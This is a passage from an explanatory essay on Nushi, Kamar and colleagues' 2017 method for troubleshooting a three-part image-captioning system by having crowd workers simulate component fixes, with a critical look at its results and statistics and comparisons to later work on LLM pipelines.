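# Nushi and Kamar on Troubleshooting Integrative AI Systems with Human Input

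## Why it is hard to say which part of an AI system failed

Many AI systems consist of several separately trained parts that pass outputs to one another to do a single task. These are called component-based, or integrative, systems. When the final output is bad, the designer has to decide which part to work on. This is often hard because a mistake can start in one part, grow in the next, or disappear before it reaches the end. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017) asked how a designer can find out which improvement would help the system most.

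Nushi and Kamar divided the problem into two questions. The first, "How does the system fail?", covers what kinds of failure occur now, how often, and in which parts. The second, "How to improve the system?", covers changes that nobody has made yet and their effect both on particular inputs and on the output overall. A designer can answer much of the first question by examining the system's output, but much of the paper depends on the claim that this is not enough to answer the second.

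Besmira Nushi began the work as an intern at Microsoft Research while pursuing a doctorate at ETH Zurich. Ece Kamar and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research mentored the internship, and the fourth author, Donald Kossmann, who held posts at both institutions, was Nushi's doctoral advisor. They released the paper as a preprint in November 2016, brought a version to a workshop at that year's NIPS machine learning conference under the title *A Human-in-the-loop Approach for Troubleshooting Machine Learning Systems*, and published it at AAAI, a large general AI conference, in February 2017. Nushi's doctoral thesis, *Quality Control and Optimization for Hybrid Crowd-Machine Learning Systems* (Nushi, 2016), gives a longer account of the same study. In September 2026, Kamar became chief technology officer of Turing, which supplies training data and environments to AI laboratories (Turing, 2026). Nushi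 (2025) lists Nvidia as current employer and responsible AI as one field of work.

### One photograph through the captioning system

The system under study writes one-sentence descriptions of photographs. One purpose of these captions is to tell visually impaired people what a picture shows. Fang and colleagues presented the system in 2015 in *From Captions to Visual Concepts and Back*, and it was already in real-world use by the time of the study. Its three parts run in sequence, and Nushi follows a snowboarding photograph through them.

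The photograph first goes to the Visual Detector, which turns it into a list of words. The detector's vocabulary is the 1,000 most common words in its training captions. A convolutional neural network, a type of network common in image recognition, scores each word on many overlapping regions of the picture, and the word's highest score in any region becomes its score for the whole picture. The training method, multiple instance learning, suits captions because a caption containing "snow" shows that there is snow somewhere in the picture but not where. The detector learns nouns, verbs and adjectives in the same way, even though "running" is an activity and "elephant" is an object. It discards words that score below a fixed cut-off. For the snowboarding photograph, the list starts with snowboard (0.96), snow (0.94) and man (0.89), and further down it includes mountain (0.87) and skis (0.71).

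The Language Model receives the list of detected words but not the photograph. It is a statistical model from 2015, much simpler than the large language models behind today's chatbots. It writes sentences using the detected words and scores each sentence by how probable every word in it is, given the other words. It learns these probabilities only from captions, using patterns of up to four words. Such a model can learn that "cat" is more likely to appear with "sleep" than with "snowboard", but it cannot check a sentence against the picture. It passes on the 500 most probable sentences with their scores. In the example, these include "A man flying through the air on a snowboard" and "A man riding skis on a snowy mountain".

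The Caption Reranker, which again has access to the photograph, chooses between the candidate sentences. It ranks them by the Language Model's score, their length, the number of objects they mention and, most important, how well they match the photograph. To measure the match, one neural network converts the photograph into a vector (a list of numbers) and another converts the sentence into a vector of the same kind. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is highest when they point the same way. The snowboard sentence ranks highest and becomes the caption.

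All three parts were trained on MSCOCO, a public collection of 160,000 photographs showing 91 types of object. People had written five captions for each picture in the training and validation portions. The designers trained each part separately on the training portion, and Nushi and colleagues took their test pictures from the validation portion. The designers never adjusted the three parts together to improve the final caption. The parts are still not independent, because the Caption Reranker learned to rank from lists of candidate sentences like those it receives from the Language Model.

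### What device repair takes for granted

Finding the faulty part is an old problem for physical devices, and there are good methods for it. Breese and Heckerman, in 1996, used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another, to estimate the state of each part of a device and to choose the next repair. According to Nushi, earlier work of this sort rests on three assumptions:

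1. Every part, and the device as a whole, is either working or broken.
2. Exactly one part is broken.
3. Repairing a part never leaves the device in a worse state.

If a device has ten parts, exactly one is broken, and replacing a part never does damage, then each replacement either fixes the device or rules out one part. Even a mechanic with no idea where to start will finish after at most ten replacements.

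None of the three holds for the captioning system. Nushi and colleagues link each of these failures to a property of learned components: continuous quality, entanglement and non-monotonic error.

The thesis uses separate notation for the quality of a system and the quality of its components. Q(S, I) is the quality of the final output when system S runs on input I, and Qᵢ(cᵢ, S, Iᵢ) is the quality of component cᵢ's output when it receives input Iᵢ. The second expression includes S because a component is good or bad only relative to the system around it. For example, a general-purpose detector should list every object in view, but doing so would make a detector for captions worse, since it should list only the objects prominent enough to mention.

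### Continuous quality

Quality is continuous when outputs fall along a scale with no natural point that separates working from broken. Nushi illustrates this with captions for elephant photographs, including "A baby elephant next to a tree" and "An elephant laying down on a beach", which differ in how good they are and in what kind of mistake they make. A caption can name the right animal but put it in the wrong place, or it can be entirely accurate and still leave out what any viewer would notice first.

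It is also not useful to ask whether an individual component "worked". For one elephant picture, the Visual Detector returned nine words, with elephant (0.96), elephants (0.94) and standing (0.90) at the top, horse (0.77) in the middle and water (0.51) at the bottom. Some words in a list like this will be right, some will be wrong, and others will be true of the picture but not worth including in the caption.

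Reference captions don't give a clear pass or fail either. A picture has many acceptable captions, so one unlike all five of its reference captions in MSCOCO may still be good. A designer can call a caption satisfactory if enough people rate it highly, but that doesn't show which part of the system caused a bad one. Usually all three parts fell somewhat short, so the designer can't assume that exactly one part is broken or that each part either works or doesn't.

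Graded quality would be a minor problem on its own, because the designer could score every part and work on the one with the lowest score. The scores have no common unit, though, since the parts do different jobs. A wrong word in a list and a clumsy sentence can be compared only by their effect on the caption. The larger problem is that this approach works only if each part's score reflects that part's own work and an improvement in one part also improves the final caption.

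### Entanglement

Components are entangled when nobody can judge the effect of one apart from the others. This happens when one component's output depends heavily on what an earlier component supplied, or when the boundary between their functions is unclear. In the paper's example, the system captioned a picture of a teddy bear and a cake "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although the picture contains no blender.

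The error starts with the Visual Detector, which put "blender" on its list. But it ranked the word fifteenth, with a score of only 0.57, compared with 0.92 for teddy, 0.90 for cake and 0.87 for bear. That is a fairly reasonable way to represent doubt. The Language Model then wrote a sentence about a blender on a cake, an odd combination, but ranked it 108th, far below "A teddy bear" and "A stuffed bear". The Caption Reranker, which had the photograph available, moved the sentence to first place, ahead of "A teddy bear in front of a birthday cake" in second.

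Nushi and colleagues hold each part partially responsible. The system would probably not have produced the caption if the detector had left out the false word, if the Language Model had better captured what people put on cakes, or if the Caption Reranker had given more weight to the detector's low score. The obvious simple fix is to raise the cut-off for words, but the same cut-off applies to every picture, so raising it enough to remove low-scoring false words will also remove some true ones.

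Nushi and Kamar conclude that one cannot separate how much each part contributed to this error. That seems right for a designer who only reads the three lists. It is too strong as a general statement, because a designer could also experiment, for example by deleting "blender" from the list and running the other two parts again to see what comes out.

Such experiments have to test combinations of repairs, however, because testing one repair at a time can make useful repairs look useless. Suppose the detector misses an important word, and the Language Model could not have built a sensible sentence around that word anyway. Adding the word alone doesn't improve the caption because the Language Model can't use it, and improving the Language Model alone doesn't help because it never receives the word. Making both repairs together produces a good caption.

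### Non-monotonic error

The last of the three assumptions, that repairs do no harm, fails when a better output from one component makes the final output worse (in the thesis's notation, Qᵢ goes up and Q goes down). Nushi and colleagues call this non-monotonic error.

Their example is another teddy bear, this one wearing glasses and sitting on a keyboard. The Visual Detector's list contained one false word, "computer", which had a high score. The table shows the list before and after correction.

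| Word | Original score | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|
| teddy | 0.92 | 1.0 |
| computer | 0.91 | removed |
| bear | 0.90 | 1.0 |
| wearing | 0.87 | 1.0 |
| keyboard | 0.84 | 1.0 |
| glasses | 0.63 | 1.0 |

The system wrote "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer" from the original list, which is wrong about the computer and otherwise fair. When given the corrected list, in which every word is true of the picture, it described "a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear", with a keyboard underneath, although there is no person in the photograph. In the captions the Language Model learned from, glasses usually appear on people rather than teddy bears, so it assigned a higher probability to a sentence with a person in it. The correction also raised the score for "glasses" from 0.63 to 1.0, which may have contributed, since the first caption had left the glasses out.

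Nushi and colleagues also describe a more general way to get the same result. Designers sometimes tune a later component to suppress the errors of an earlier one, and this tuning does harm once the earlier errors are gone. The teddy bear seems to be a different case. The Language Model could not describe an unusual scene, and the faulty word list happened to steer it toward a simpler sentence. Nobody had tuned the model to expect a false "computer". Where tuning is the cause, retuning the later component might be enough, but a Language Model that cannot describe a bear wearing glasses needs replacing or substantial work.

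The blender and glasses examples also show that a designer can infer little from one failure. The Language Model strayed too far from ordinary scenes in the blender example, where a stronger preference for common ones would have helped, but that same preference led it to add a person who was not there in the glasses example. Nushi describes the Language Model's common sense as a delicate trade-off between statistical knowledge and the detected words, and a designer who adjusted it after studying only one of the pictures would risk making the caption for the other worse.

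### From the three properties to the limits of inspection

The argument that inspection cannot guide improvement can now be put in order.

1. A designer who inspects the system sees what each part produced from the inputs it actually received.
2. Since quality is continuous, the designer will find faults in every part, and no single broken one.
3. Since the parts are entangled, the size of a visible fault does not measure how much it contributed to the bad caption.
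4. Since error can be non-monotonic, removing a fault may help the caption, leave it alone or damage it.
5. The value of an improvement therefore depends on how the later parts would respond to an output they have not yet received, and no record of the present system contains that response.

The last step matters most. An engineer can often predict from an ordinary machine's design how the rest of it will behave once a part works properly. A designer can't predict this way what a learned Language Model will write when the word "computer" is removed from its list, so someone has to run the model to find out.

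The examples of the blender and the bear with glasses prove that entanglement and non-monotonic error occur, so "fix whatever looks worst" is not a safe rule. They do not show how often the rule fails, and if such cases were one in a thousand, a sensible designer would use it anyway. The case for taking the problem seriously is therefore partly empirical. One early sign in its favor is that the captioning system's designers had expected work on the Visual Detector to help more than work on the Caption Reranker, and the measurements contradicted this.

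The usual remedy for a weak component is more training data, but developers still have to know which component needs it. Active learning, a family of methods for choosing which examples people should label next, applies to a single component such as a classifier and does not help developers decide which of three components should get the labels. Nushi adds that new data does not fix some errors, because the model behind them has stopped improving.

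The designer needs runs of the system in which one part's output is better than it is today. Building a better part would take engineering work before the designer knows whether that part is worth improving, so Nushi and colleagues paid crowd workers, who do small online tasks for a few cents each, to correct the outputs by hand.

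## How crowd workers stood in for better components

A component fix is a human correction of one component's output that stands in for a better version of that component. Workers see the component's input and output and read an explanation of the whole system's purpose. They don't need to know how the component works. Nushi writes c₁^(f₂) for applying fix f₂ to the output of component c₁.

A fix workflow is one run of the system with a chosen set of component fixes applied. The notation lists the components in order, each with its fixes. Take the photograph of the teddy bear on a keyboard, whose word list contained a false "computer". If c₁ is the Visual Detector and f₂ is the fix "remove objects", the workflow is

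F = {c₁^(f₂), c₂, c₃}

Workers delete "computer" and any other false object from the list. The Language Model (c₂) and the Caption Reranker (c₃) then run on the shorter list without human help.

Nushi designed seven fixes for the captioning system. Four apply to the Visual Detector (add objects, remove objects, add activities, remove activities), two to the Language Model (remove implausible captions, remove disfluent captions) and one to the Caption Reranker (choose again from its top ten captions). Fixes are numbered separately for each component, so the complete workflow, which uses all seven, is written {c₁^(f₁f₂f₃f₄), c₂^(f₁f₂), c₃^(f₁)}.

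Each of the seven fixes can be applied or left out, so there are 127 possible workflows with at least one fix. The designer chooses which fixes to pay for. Nushi reports results for ten workflows, nine that fix a single component and one that is the complete workflow.

### The four steps

1. Workers rate the captions that the current system produces.
2. For each fix in the workflow, workers correct the component's output.
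3. The rest of the system runs on the corrected output.
4. Workers rate the new captions on the same scales.

The difference between the two sets of ratings is the estimated value of the fix. If the ratings fall even though the component's own output improved, the designer has found a non-monotonic error, and Nushi and colleagues advise against building that improvement while the system is in its current state. If two fixes help little separately but a lot together, the components are entangled. Each run also produces a log of failures, corrections and ratings, which the designer can search for the most effective combination of improvements.

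A workflow that fixes several components must repeat steps 2 and 3 for each one, in the order they run. After workers correct the word list, the Language Model generates different sentences and the Caption Reranker returns a different top ten. Choices workers had made among the old ten captions would be useless, because the repaired system may never produce those captions. However, Nushi could reuse from one workflow to the next workers' judgments of whether a single sentence was fluent, because fluency does not depend on the photograph.

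### Correcting the word list

Nushi and colleagues developed the tasks over several rounds with the captioning system's designers, so that each correction would resemble an improvement someone could build.

For the Visual Detector, workers corrected only nouns and verbs, because they could tell from the photograph whether a word like "umbrella" belonged in its caption. They couldn't judge "in front of" the same way, since a list of words doesn't include which object is in front of which. Nushi left such mistakes to the Caption Reranker.

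In the object task, workers saw the photograph with the nouns from the list and could delete nouns or add new ones. They were instructed to delete nouns for objects that were in the picture but not prominent enough to mention. If a worker wanted to add a word outside the system's 1,000-word vocabulary, the task searched WordNet, a database that links words by meaning, for a synonym or broader term in the vocabulary, such as "food" for "pancakes". If the search failed, the worker could still add the original word, which at least showed the designers what the vocabulary lacked. The activity task worked the same way, except that workers could leave the list as it was or submit an empty one, because the detector usually listed few activities.

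Workers added and removed words in the same task, but Nushi analyzed the two kinds of change separately. Removing false words imitates a detector with better precision (the share of listed words that are correct), while adding missing words imitates one with better recall (the share of correct words that are listed). These are different engineering goals, so it helps a designer to know which improves captions more.

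The corrected list also had new confidence scores, based on how many workers agreed on each word. A fix could therefore change both the words and their scores, and the caption ratings do not separate the two effects.

### Filtering and choosing captions

For the Language Model tasks, workers saw sentences without the photographs, since the Language Model has no access to them either. One task asked whether a caption described a likely real-world situation. "A cat playing a video game," for example, describes an unlikely one. The other asked workers to score a caption's fluency from 1 to 5 and highlight the words that made it less fluent. Nushi then removed other captions containing the same faulty phrase, so a single answer could filter out many sentences. To limit the cost, workers checked only the captions that reached the Caption Reranker's top ten, not all 500 candidates.

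In these two fixes, workers only delete sentences and never add a caption that the Language Model failed to write. The fixes simulate a model that makes fewer mistakes, which is a much smaller improvement than being able to describe more kinds of scene. The plausibility task could even remove correct captions of unusual photographs, because a worker who cannot see the picture has little reason to keep a true sentence about a teddy bear wearing glasses. A small gain from these fixes would therefore be weak evidence about how much a more capable Language Model would improve the system.

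For the Caption Reranker, workers saw the photograph and its top ten captions in random order, which kept the original ranking from influencing them. They picked up to three that fit best, or reported that none fit. The caption with the most votes became the system's output.

### Rating the captions

The rating task showed a photograph with one caption and asked for five scores:

| Measure | Scale | What workers judged |
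|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 to 5 | Whether the information in the caption is correct |
| Detail | 1 to 5 | Whether the caption mentions what is important in the picture |
| Language | 1 to 5 | Whether the caption is fluent |
| Common sense | 0 or 1 | Whether the caption describes the picture in a way that makes sense |
| Overall | 1 to 5 | How satisfied the worker is with the caption |

Workers got a description and examples for each measure but no rule for reaching the overall score. Nushi wanted to know how satisfied people were, and a rule would have fixed in advance whether accuracy mattered more than detail. The instructions even stated that a caption could have a perfect overall score without perfect scores elsewhere, and the reverse. The drawback is that two workers can give the same caption different overall scores because they value different things.

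A caption counts as satisfactory if most of the workers rating it gave it 4 or 5 overall. This is the study's main measure, so the results depend on the one score that workers had no instructions for. Using that score seems right for a system meant to serve users, but the raters were sighted people looking at the photographs, and a blind user may want something else from a caption.

### Quality control and cost

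The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, and the tests used 1,000 randomly chosen MSCOCO photographs. There was no answer key, so Nushi and colleagues used disagreement between workers as a first sign of careless answers. Because honest people also disagree about captions, the team examined individual cases before rejecting anyone's work. They released the tasks in small batches (250 image-caption pairs, for example) to keep workers from tiring or settling into a wrong habit, and sent feedback to individual workers between batches. They then combined the answers by majority vote.

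Nushi and colleagues put the cost of the complete workflow at no more than $1,850. The last column below shows each total recalculated from the other figures in its row.

| Task | Items | Pay per answer | Workers per item | Stated total | Recalculated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct objects | 1,000 | $0.05 | 3 | $250 | $150 |
| Correct activities | 1,000 | $0.04 | 3 | $200 | $120 |
| Mark implausible captions | up to 10,000 | $0.02 | 3 | $600 | $600 |
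| Mark captions that are not fluent | up to 10,000 | $0.01 | 3 | $300 | $300 |
| Choose among ten captions | 1,000 | $0.05 | 5 | $250 | $250 |
| Rate captions | 1,000 | $0.05 | 5 | $250 | $250 |
| All tasks | | | | $1,850 | $1,670 |

The stated total costs for the two Visual Detector tasks match five workers per item, but the table lists three. The thesis has the same mismatch, so it is unclear whether the number of workers or the cost is wrong. The overall total also includes only one round of ratings, while the method needs one before the fixes and one after. A second round would bring the stated total to $2,100.

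Evaluating further workflows costs less because the system produces many sentences that workers have already checked. After the first Language Model workflow, each of the others produced at most a quarter as many new sentences to check. By any of these counts, the method costs little compared with months of engineering on the wrong component.

### How new the method was

Parikh and Zitnick (2011) had already replaced software components with people in *Finding the Weakest Link in Person Detectors*, a study of a program that finds people in photographs. The program extracts visual features, detects body parts, checks whether the parts are arranged like a person, and removes duplicate detections. Workers on Mechanical Turk took over these stages in eight combinations. To replace the part detector, ten people looked at each small patch of a picture, without its surroundings, and labeled it as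 a head, a leg, not a person and so on. On the harder of two photograph collections, using these labels raised average precision, a measure of detection quality that runs from 0 to 1, by as much as 0.24. Human judgment of how the parts were arranged made no consistent difference. Parikh and Zitnick concluded that part detection was the weakest link.

*Oracle Performance for Visual Captioning* (Yao, Ballas and colleagues, 2015) estimated upper bounds for captioning without replacing any component with people. A parser extracted nouns, verbs and adjectives from the reference captions, and a language model learned to write captions from those words, as if a perfect detector had supplied them. The best captioning systems of the time did only as well as this model did with fewer than 100 words of each type.

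Nushi and colleagues cite both studies and argue that replacing components in this way describes the current system but doesn't show how to improve it. They write that their own method differs because it measures the effect of particular fixes.

Earlier researchers had also tried to find out which components were most worth improving. Parikh and Zitnick did this in *Human-Debugging of Machines* (2011) and presented their approach as a way to direct future research. Yao and colleagues recommended more work on the visual step, and suggested that making detected words more accurate would help more than detecting more of them. The basic procedure was standard teaching material. In his Stanford lecture slides, *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, Ng tells students to substitute the correct output for each component in turn and see how much accuracy rises.

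Mottaghi, Fidler and colleagues had already used human stand-ins to improve an automatic system in *Human-Machine CRFs for Identifying Bottlenecks in Holistic Scene Understanding* (2014), which the 2017 paper does not cite. They had people label small regions of photographs in place of a machine classifier. The people were less accurate than the classifier, at 72.2% against 77.4%, but their labels raised the whole system's accuracy from 77.2% to 82.3%. The classifier tended to confuse things that appear side by side, such as birds and grass, while people confused things that look alike. Mottaghi and colleagues therefore added a classifier that looked at smaller areas, and the fully automatic system improved by 2.4%.

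In the earlier human studies, people did a component's job from scratch, whereas Nushi's workers mostly corrected what the component had produced. Because the corrections were divided into types, a designer could learn from the results which kind of improvement to make as well as where to make it. People also judged the final output, which matters more for captions than for detection, where an answer key exists. But in the Caption Reranker task workers simply replaced the component, and Yao and colleagues had already varied the number and the accuracy of the words separately. So the difference is one of degree. Nushi and colleagues made an existing idea more detailed and turned it into a general procedure.

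After every replacement, Mottaghi and colleagues retrained the model that combines the components, so they measured how much a better component helps once the rest of the system has adapted to it. Nushi's workflows leave the later components unchanged and measure how much it helps the current system. A fix that appears harmful in such a workflow could still help after retraining.

### Where the method applies

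The method requires a system made of separable parts with clearly defined inputs and outputs that people can read. The parts may branch but not form a loop. If a system's existing parts don't qualify, Nushi and colleagues suggest drawing new boundaries where the data passing through is readable.

Readability is the harder condition to meet. Workers can reorder ten captions, but they could not correct the vectors that the Caption Reranker computes from them. Parikh and Zitnick showed people lists of 32 numbers as pictures, and accuracy on one task ranged from 34% with colored bars to 50% with a heat map. When workers depend on such a display, a poor result may reflect the display rather than the component.

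Nushi and colleagues also considered whether the method would suit a question-answering system and an email-based reminder tool. They judged both compatible with it but ran no experiments on either.

Nushi and Kamar propose three extensions. Workers could stand in for a component that does not exist yet, so that designers can find out whether it is worth building. Designers could test changes to the architecture, for example by showing the photograph to the workers who correct the Language Model. Since nobody builds a flawless component, designers could also simulate a partial improvement by applying only some of the human corrections.

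Designers will usually be able to improve a component only partially, and partial improvement is difficult to simulate well. Yao and colleagues had tried a version of this by replacing a share of the correct words with random wrong ones. But real detectors don't make random mistakes, and the region labels of Mottaghi and colleagues show that the kind of mistake can matter more than the number. If a designer applies a random half of the corrections, the result may behave quite differently from a real detector that makes half as many mistakes.

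## What the simulated fixes showed, and how far to trust them

Before any fixes, 57.8% of the 1,000 test photographs had a satisfactory caption, meaning one that most of its raters scored 4 or 5 overall. With all seven fixes applied, 86.9% did. The table gives the results Nushi and colleagues report for each component, with the gains calculated in two ways.

| Fixes applied | Satisfactory captions | Gain in points | Relative gain | Language (1 to 5) | Common sense (0 to 1) |
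|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | | | 4.509 | 0.957 |
| Visual Detector | 68.0% | 10.2 | 18% | 4.432 | 0.942 |
| Language Model | 59.3% | 1.5 | 3% | 4.632 | 0.982 |
| Caption Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 | 27% | 4.626 | 0.988 |
| All | 86.9% | 29.1 | 50% | 4.660 | 0.998 |

The gains the paper emphasizes (18%, 3%, 27% and 50%) are all relative. The 50% gain means that the number of photographs with a satisfactory caption rose from 578 to 869, a gain of 29.1 percentage points.

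Most of the bad captions were fluent sentences with the wrong content. Unsatisfactory captions averaged 4.26 for language but only 2.58 for accuracy and 2.60 for detail. That helps explain why the Language Model fixes, which removed clumsy and implausible sentences, helped so little. Nushi and colleagues add that most captions with language mistakes also had other problems, which these fixes could not repair.

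Almost all of the gain from fixing the Visual Detector came from removing false words. Removals alone raised the share of satisfactory captions to 66.8%, and additions alone raised it to 58.5%. Workers cut the average list of nouns from 12.2 to 5.7. They judged that only 44% of the detected nouns belonged in the caption, but the detector had found about nine in ten of the nouns that did, so there was little to add. In one successful case, workers replaced "kite" with "umbrella", and the new caption described an umbrella in a field of flowers.

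The complete workflow still failed on 13.1% of the photographs. Nushi sorted the failures into pictures with complex relationships between objects, pictures of rare things such as a guitar, which was not in the system's vocabulary, and pictures that people describe in so many ways that raters disagreed.

### Why reranking helped most

The designers had expected more from the Visual Detector, but the Caption Reranker often failed to select a better caption that was available. When workers chose from its top ten captions, the winning caption changed for 76.9% of the photographs, and for 46.1% no worker picked the system's choice.

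In a 2018 summary of the study, Nushi and colleagues attribute the result to entanglement between the first two components, which kept a better word list from producing a better sentence. The 2017 paper also gives a simpler reason. The Caption Reranker comes last, so no later component can undo an improvement there before it reaches the user. Any final component has this advantage, whether or not the earlier ones are entangled, so the Reranker's lead is not by itself evidence of entanglement.

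Even with perfect choices, reranking alone could satisfy people on at most 80.8% of the photographs, because for the other 19.2%, most workers reported that none of the ten captions fit. The complete workflow passed that limit because the earlier fixes gave the Reranker better sentences to choose from.

Nushi and colleagues advised the designers to work on the Caption Reranker first. It often chose sentences with words the detector had scored low, so they suggested giving more weight to the similarity between picture and caption. They also recommended making the Visual Detector more precise, but only together with a more capable Language Model. The workers' corrections could serve as training data or as a filter for immediate use. A filter built from phrases and sentences that workers had flagged in the 1,000 test photographs removed 16.1% of the system's top captions across the full validation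 set of 40,504.

The paper does not report a test of any of these changes, so it is unknown whether the advice would have worked on the captioning system. Mottaghi and colleagues, by contrast, built the improvement their human experiment suggested and measured a gain.

### Did better outputs make captions worse?

When workers corrected the activity words, the share of satisfactory captions fell from 57.8% to 57.1%, so Nushi and colleagues conclude that these fixes caused non-monotonic error. They say this happened because the Language Model could not build sensible sentences from the corrected words, and they give the example "A woman holding an office".

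That fall is seven photographs out of 1,000, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. This omission is still common. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (Zhang and Chang, 2026) examined 33 comparisons of agents carrying out real tasks before and after a replacement, and only 14 reported the uncertainty of the difference. McNemar's test gives a rough check by counting how many photographs changed category in each direction. A net loss of seven would be significant at the usual 5% level only if no more than nine photographs had changed category in total. The Language Model fixes moved 63, so nine is implausibly few, and the fall in the satisfactory share could easily be noise.

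The language scores provide better evidence. They fell by about 0.08 in each of the three workflows that removed activity words (activity fixes, removals, and all Visual Detector fixes together). They stayed within 0.012 of the original in the two workflows that did not remove any (object fixes and additions). A fall of 0.08 would be within the margin of error only if average language scores had a standard deviation across captions of about 0.9 or more, which is unlikely when the mean is 4.5 and the maximum is 5. So the drop is probably real, and it seems to happen because deleting verbs leaves the Language Model with too little to build a fluent sentence.

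Common sense fell from 0.957 to 0.942 after the Visual Detector fixes, but this is weaker evidence because the 1.5-point drop is within the margin of error of about 1.9 points.

Automatic scores also fell after the activity fixes. CIDEr, for example, went from 0.974 to 0.948. These scores compare a caption with the five reference captions, so they avoid any noise from new raters. The paper gives no margin of error for them either, but the drop makes it less likely that the raters missed a benefit from correcting activities.

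Even where a drop is real, its cause is uncertain, because the corrections also changed the words' confidence scores, as with "glasses" in the teddy bear example. Running the system on the corrected words with their original scores would have separated the two effects with almost no extra work.

Harm from the fixes is easier to find in individual captions than in the averages. Of the 578 photographs that began with a satisfactory caption, about 97 no longer had one after the Visual Detector fixes, while about 199 photographs that began without one gained one. Nushi and colleagues attribute such losses to non-monotonic error.

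Part of the loss may instead be regression to the mean. Five workers rated each caption, and some captions counted as satisfactory only because of which workers happened to rate them. If each worker has a 60% chance of scoring a certain caption 4 or 5, a panel of five will find it satisfactory 68% of the time, so a second panel would reject the same unchanged caption almost one time in three. The same effect lifts some captions out of the unsatisfactory group, so it should not distort the overall shares much, but it does exaggerate the damage among captions that started out good. A second round of ratings for the original captions would have measured the effect.

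The Caption Reranker fixes also replaced most captions, yet only 32 photographs lost a satisfactory one. This suggests some of the 97 losses were real. The comparison is only partial, because people had chosen the new captions in the Reranker workflow, which would have offset some of the regression.

Newer work offers better statistical evidence that repairs can do harm. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied chains of calls to large language models that solve mathematics problems, in which each later stage sees only the message from the stage before it. They repaired one stage by showing it the original problem again. In a chain that lost information at a known point, repairing the stage just before the loss lowered final accuracy on one benchmark by 0.5 to 7 points compared with no repair, for all seven models tested. On a second benchmark, it lowered accuracy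 for three of the seven. This is similar to non-monotonic error but not a clear case of it, because giving a stage more information does not necessarily improve that stage's own output.

Although improving a component can make a system worse, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025) found in *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* that a system's performance often rises with the performance of each module when the others stay fixed. They used this to choose a language model for each module in turn, and the resulting systems were 5% to 70% more accurate than systems that used one model for every module. They acknowledge that system performance does not always rise this way. A designer can reasonably expect a better component to help, but should still run the whole system to check.

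### How much did the components depend on each other?

If two components are entangled, fixing both should have a different effect from the sum of fixing each alone. The three components' separate gains add up to 27.5 points, and the complete workflow gained 29.1. The 1.6-point gap is too small to distinguish from noise, which seems to suggest that the components hardly interacted.

But adding points is only one way to define "no interaction", and it assumes that the three sets of fixes correct failures on different photographs. Another is to assume that each set corrects a constant fraction of whatever failures remain. The Visual Detector fixes left 76% of failures in place, the Language Model fixes 96% and the Caption Reranker fixes 63%. Multiplying these leaves 46% of the original failures, so the complete workflow would have reached 80.7%. It actually reached 86.9%, so by this measure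 the fixes helped one another. We can't tell from the totals which definition fits better, or whether one pair of components helped each other while another pair interfered.

To measure entanglement between two components, a designer needs four runs: neither fixed, each fixed alone, and both fixed. Zhang and Chang make the same point about software agents, where the effect of one part can depend on its partner. For the Visual Detector (V) and the Language Model (L), with S standing for the satisfactory share, the interaction is

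S(V and L) − S(V) − S(L) + S(neither) = S(V and L) − 69.5%

Nushi and colleagues report three of the four runs. The missing run fixes both components and leaves the Caption Reranker unchanged. A result well above 69.5% there would have directly supported their claim. The method they describe calls for such combinations, but neither the paper nor Nushi's longer account includes a workflow that fixes exactly two components.

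Testing every combination of components can reveal a lot. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) covers all 32 combinations of five components in an agent built on a small language model. In the main set of runs, every combination that added components to tool use scored lower on a question-answering test than tool use alone. Over ten repeats of the comparison, tool use alone averaged 0.233 and all five components together averaged 0.177. The captioning system has only three components, which makes eight combinations, and Nushi and colleagues had already run five of them.

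The evidence for entanglement in the captioning system rests on examples. In one, the word "horse" was on the list both before and after correction, but the Language Model produced no sentence that matched the scene because it gave the scene too low a probability. Such cases show that a weak Language Model can prevent a good word list from leading to a good caption. No one has measured how often this happened, so the advice to improve the word list and the Language Model together is plausible but untested.

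### What the ranking can tell a designer

The Caption Reranker leads the Visual Detector by 5.6 points, which is more than the margin of error of about 4. But the ranking is harder to trust because the three sets of fixes were not equally strong.

In the Caption Reranker fix, people chose the final caption by nearly the same standard that people then used to rate it. The corrected word lists passed through two unimproved components before anyone rated the result.

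The Language Model had the weakest test, because workers could only delete sentences, and only from the top ten of 500 candidates. Nushi and colleagues defend the limit of ten by arguing that many of the candidates never become the final caption. The measured gain of 3% is also uncertain, since 39 photographs improved and 24 got worse (p ≈ 0.08). So small a gain is a poor reason to neglect the Language Model, and Nushi and colleagues still recommended a more capable one.

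The 15.8 points are best read as an estimate of the gain from human-quality choices among the existing captions. The experiment did not measure how close an engineer could get to that quality or how long it would take, and a designer also needs to know both.

Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, show that a practical fix can have very different results from a perfect one. Their customer service agent has four modules, each a call to a language model: one rewrites the request, one plans, one (the router) chooses a tool, and one writes the reply. They replaced one module's output at a time with a stronger model's, and failures fell most when they replaced the router's. But adding five corrected examples to the router's prompt made two of the three agents they tested worse. Adding examples to the rewriting module gave better results on all three. Rewriting the router's instructions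 or giving it a stronger model made almost no difference.

Yoon and Kim suggest that later modules adapt to the usual errors of earlier ones, so correcting those errors disrupts the later modules. They present this as a hypothesis because they had only three agents. Their practical finding, which does not depend on the hypothesis, is that the component where a perfect output would help most may be a bad place for the repair a developer can actually make.

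### Would retraining remove the harm?

Nushi's workflows left the later components unchanged, so any harm they revealed might disappear once developers retrained those components on the improved output. It is uncertain whether retraining would have fixed the captioning system. It might have adapted the Language Model to corrected word lists and the Caption Reranker to new candidate sentences. But the Language Model would still have learned from the same captions, in which glasses usually appear on people, so it might still have failed to describe a bear wearing them.

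Retraining is not a general cure either. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, define a self-defeating improvement as a change that makes one model better by its own test but makes a later model worse, even after developers retrain the later model. They divide the later model's avoidable error into three parts that add up to the total:

1. Upstream error is what even the best possible later model would lose because of flaws in the output it receives. It can grow if the earlier model improves on things that the later task does not need and gets worse on things that it does.
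2. Downstream approximation error arises when the later model is too simple to use its input well. For example, more accurate positions for a set of points may be impossible to separate with a straight line, and a straight line may be all that the later model can draw.
3. Downstream estimation error comes from limited training data. The improved input may call for a more complicated rule, which the later model cannot learn from the examples available.

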